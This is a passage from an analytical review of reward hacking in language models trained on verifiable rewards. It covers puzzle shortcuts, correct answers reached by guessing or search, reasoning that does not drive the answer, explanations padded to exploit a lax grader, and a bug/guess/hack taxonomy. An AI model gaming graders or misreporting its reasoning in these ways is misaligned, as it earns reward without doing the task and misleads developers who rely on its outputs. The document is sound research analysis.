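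Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they class as trained without it took any, including GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. But they presume how OpenAI's models were trained, since OpenAI has not published its methods, and two OLMo-3 models known to have had RLVR took no shortcuts either. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, which left them fewer chances to take a shortcut. GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three-quarters of the shortcuts in the study. The fairest comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which took no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup with longer reinforcement learning and took 13 in 1,000 puzzles.

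Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the grader. They rewarded one copy using the label check on the original puzzle and the other using the check on the renamed puzzle. With the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the label score kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renamed-puzzle check, the two scores stayed together throughout.

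This was one run of each kind, with a small model and one type of puzzle. Renaming also cannot catch every shortcut. A program could fully describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars and join the descriptions with "or", without naming any train. It would pass on the renamed copy but would probably misjudge a new train. Grading the rule on trains that the model has not seen would catch this shortcut too.

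Mathematics questions rarely contain their own answers, so a model can seldom pass by copying from the question. The closest equivalent is to restate the problem as the answer, for example with an unevaluated integral that the grader accepts.

### Right answers by the wrong method

A model can reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual review of a 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 questions from MATH. Among the answers with the correct final result, about 8 per cent had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. At the hardest level the share was 30 per cent, though that figure is rough because there were only 20 questions per level.

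They also looked at questions for which the model's most common answer was wrong and only one of its 256 samples was right. They estimated that about 30 per cent of these lone successes had faulty reasoning. Judging by this one older model, the lone successes that GRPO reinforces most strongly are also the most likely to have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

In August 2026, Ren, Zhai and colleagues measured something similar in newer models in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They call it "solution hacking" when a model gives a correct answer but its solution replaces the essential step with guessing, searching or an unproved formula. In one example, a model asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope gets stuck on the physics, writes that it recalls the answer is a parabola, and adds a two-line justification.

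One study covered 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Three language models judged each solution by majority vote, without seeing the reference answer, and no model judged its own work. Of the answers that counted as correct, the judges flagged 8.2 per cent of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0 per cent from GPT-5.5, 21.2 per cent from Claude Opus 4.7 and 44.1 per cent from GPT-4.1.

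In the study's other headline figures, the judges flagged 2.2 per cent of all solutions to textbook problems, 28.3 per cent to competition problems and 37.4 per cent to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts. These figures need more care because they include wrong answers, although the definition requires a correct one, and because the harder groups include weaker models. With only the strongest version of each model family, the figures are 2.2, 16.1 and 26.3 per cent, which is still a steep rise.

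Experts with doctorates labelled 300 of the solutions, and the judges agreed with them 75.4 per cent of the time. The judges missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their estimated shortcut rates lower bounds. At those error rates, however, misses outnumber false alarms only if more than about 30 per cent of solutions are shortcuts, so a low estimate could overstate how often a strong model takes them. But a separate correction based on the expert labels raised the estimates for the three strongest models in every subject.

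Models seem to take shortcuts more often when the answer is short. Ren and colleagues found higher shortcut rates on questions that ask for an integer or the name of a substance than on those that ask for a formula, and they call the pattern suggestive. If it holds, the whole-number answers that make grading reliable also make candidate answers easier to search for and check.

They also told three models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. The models declined 22.5 per cent of the questions. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from correct answers the models had not properly derived.

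Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on final answers might be the cause, but they trained no models. They reason that if a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, guessing and checking is always at least as good as giving up. Their measurements do not clearly support the conjecture. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not design as a reasoning model, had the highest rate. Across successive versions, the rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent for GPT and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent for Gemini. Claude Opus fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent, then rose to 35.2 with version 4.8. The newer models were also more capable, which could hide an effect of training. Testing the conjecture would require a paired experiment like Helff and colleagues'.

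### What the developer wanted

The case for exact match is strong within limits. On mathematics with short answers, rule-based graders have a precision of about 99 per cent or better. If a developer wants only correct answers, an unorthodox method that produces them is not a problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that wanting only correct answers is a choice, and that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The 99 per cent figure does not count these false positives because it measures only whether answers are correct.

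In training, however, the developer already has the answer and wants a model that will answer new questions, so a shortcut is harmless if it also works on those. Numerical search often does, but a lucky guess or a list of train names does not, even though each earned a full reward.

There is some evidence that rewarding sound reasoning also improves answers. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for graders and not the method by Cui and colleagues, compares two training rewards. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, either checked only the final answer or also required the reasoning to be consistent with it. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 43.2 per cent with the answer-only reward and 47.1 per cent with the stricter one. Six of the seven scores rose, but the score on SuperGPQA fell from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent. Because the answer-only grader was a language model, the comparison might differ for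 a string-matching grader, but the result gives developers who care only about accuracy a reason to check the reasoning.

A developer may also want to read a model's reasoning, perhaps to check its advice. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning short at different points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its probability for the final answer changed. A small change means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy generally improved, but on 19 tasks the reasoning came to matter less to the answer. On tasks where it ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer without reasoning did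 about as well. They fixed the problem without lowering accuracy by also rewarding reasoning that affects the answer and is clear enough for another model to follow.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that a program can check exactly. A model explains why a security policy allows or blocks a request, and the program computes which features of the request determined the decision. A grader that checked only the decision picked the worse of two explanations 50.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The model learned almost nothing from training on this grader, because it already got nearly every decision right and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. The quality of its explanations went from 0.731 to 0.714, compared with an average of 0.871 after training on the exact check.

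Checking the reasons carelessly was worse. One of their graders rewarded explanations that cited enough features to determine the decision but did not penalise extra features. The model learned to cite more and more features, in one case eight where three were enough. Its score on that grader reached 0.940 while the true quality fell to 0.667. A containment check on a list of cities has the same weakness, so moving the reward from the answer to the reasons does not by itself remove the loophole.

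### Bug, guess or hack

These cases need different fixes, though developers often call them all reward hacking. A grader bug marks a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, however the model reached it. A lucky guess is a correct answer that the model's work made no more likely than chance. In reward hacking, the policy repeatedly earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted to measure.

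A developer can sometimes find a bug by reading one response. To identify a guess, the developer has to sample the same question again and see whether the success recurs. A hack shows up over many responses as a gap between the reward and some better measure of the task. The categories can overlap. Helff and colleagues' label check has a bug, since it accepts something that is not a rule as a rule, and their model learned to hack it. Rejecting a correct answer because of a full stop is also a bug, but no policy can exploit it.

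Suppose option C is correct for 31 per cent of the four-option questions in a training set, and the policy picks C whenever it cannot solve a question. The grader marks every answer correctly, so it has no bug, and each success on its own looks like a lucky guess. But guessing C earns 0.31 on average, compared with 0.25 for a random letter, and training can reinforce the habit, which makes it a hack, though a weak one. Changing the grader would not help, but shuffling the options each time a question appears would remove the advantage.

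An answer of 10,001 to a counting problem whose answer is 10,000 is harder to classify. If the model miscounted an endpoint and the grader's tolerance accepted the answer, that is only a bug. After thousands of such rewards, though, the policy may stop checking endpoints because it is rewarded either way. It would then be earning rewards while skipping part of the task, which fits the definition of a hack even though no single response contains a trick. Egashira and colleagues' tolerance runs looked like this, and the problem was visible only in the oracle reward, which a developer with an ordinary grader does not have.

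The most debatable example from Ren and colleagues is a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so no other six primes could have matched, and the model's check proves its answer. The method did not rely on a bug or luck, and it would work on any similar question. It is a hack only if the developer wanted a particular derivation. A string grader cannot enforce that, so the developer would do better to change the question, for example by choosing primes of very different sizes so that the sixth root does not help locate them.
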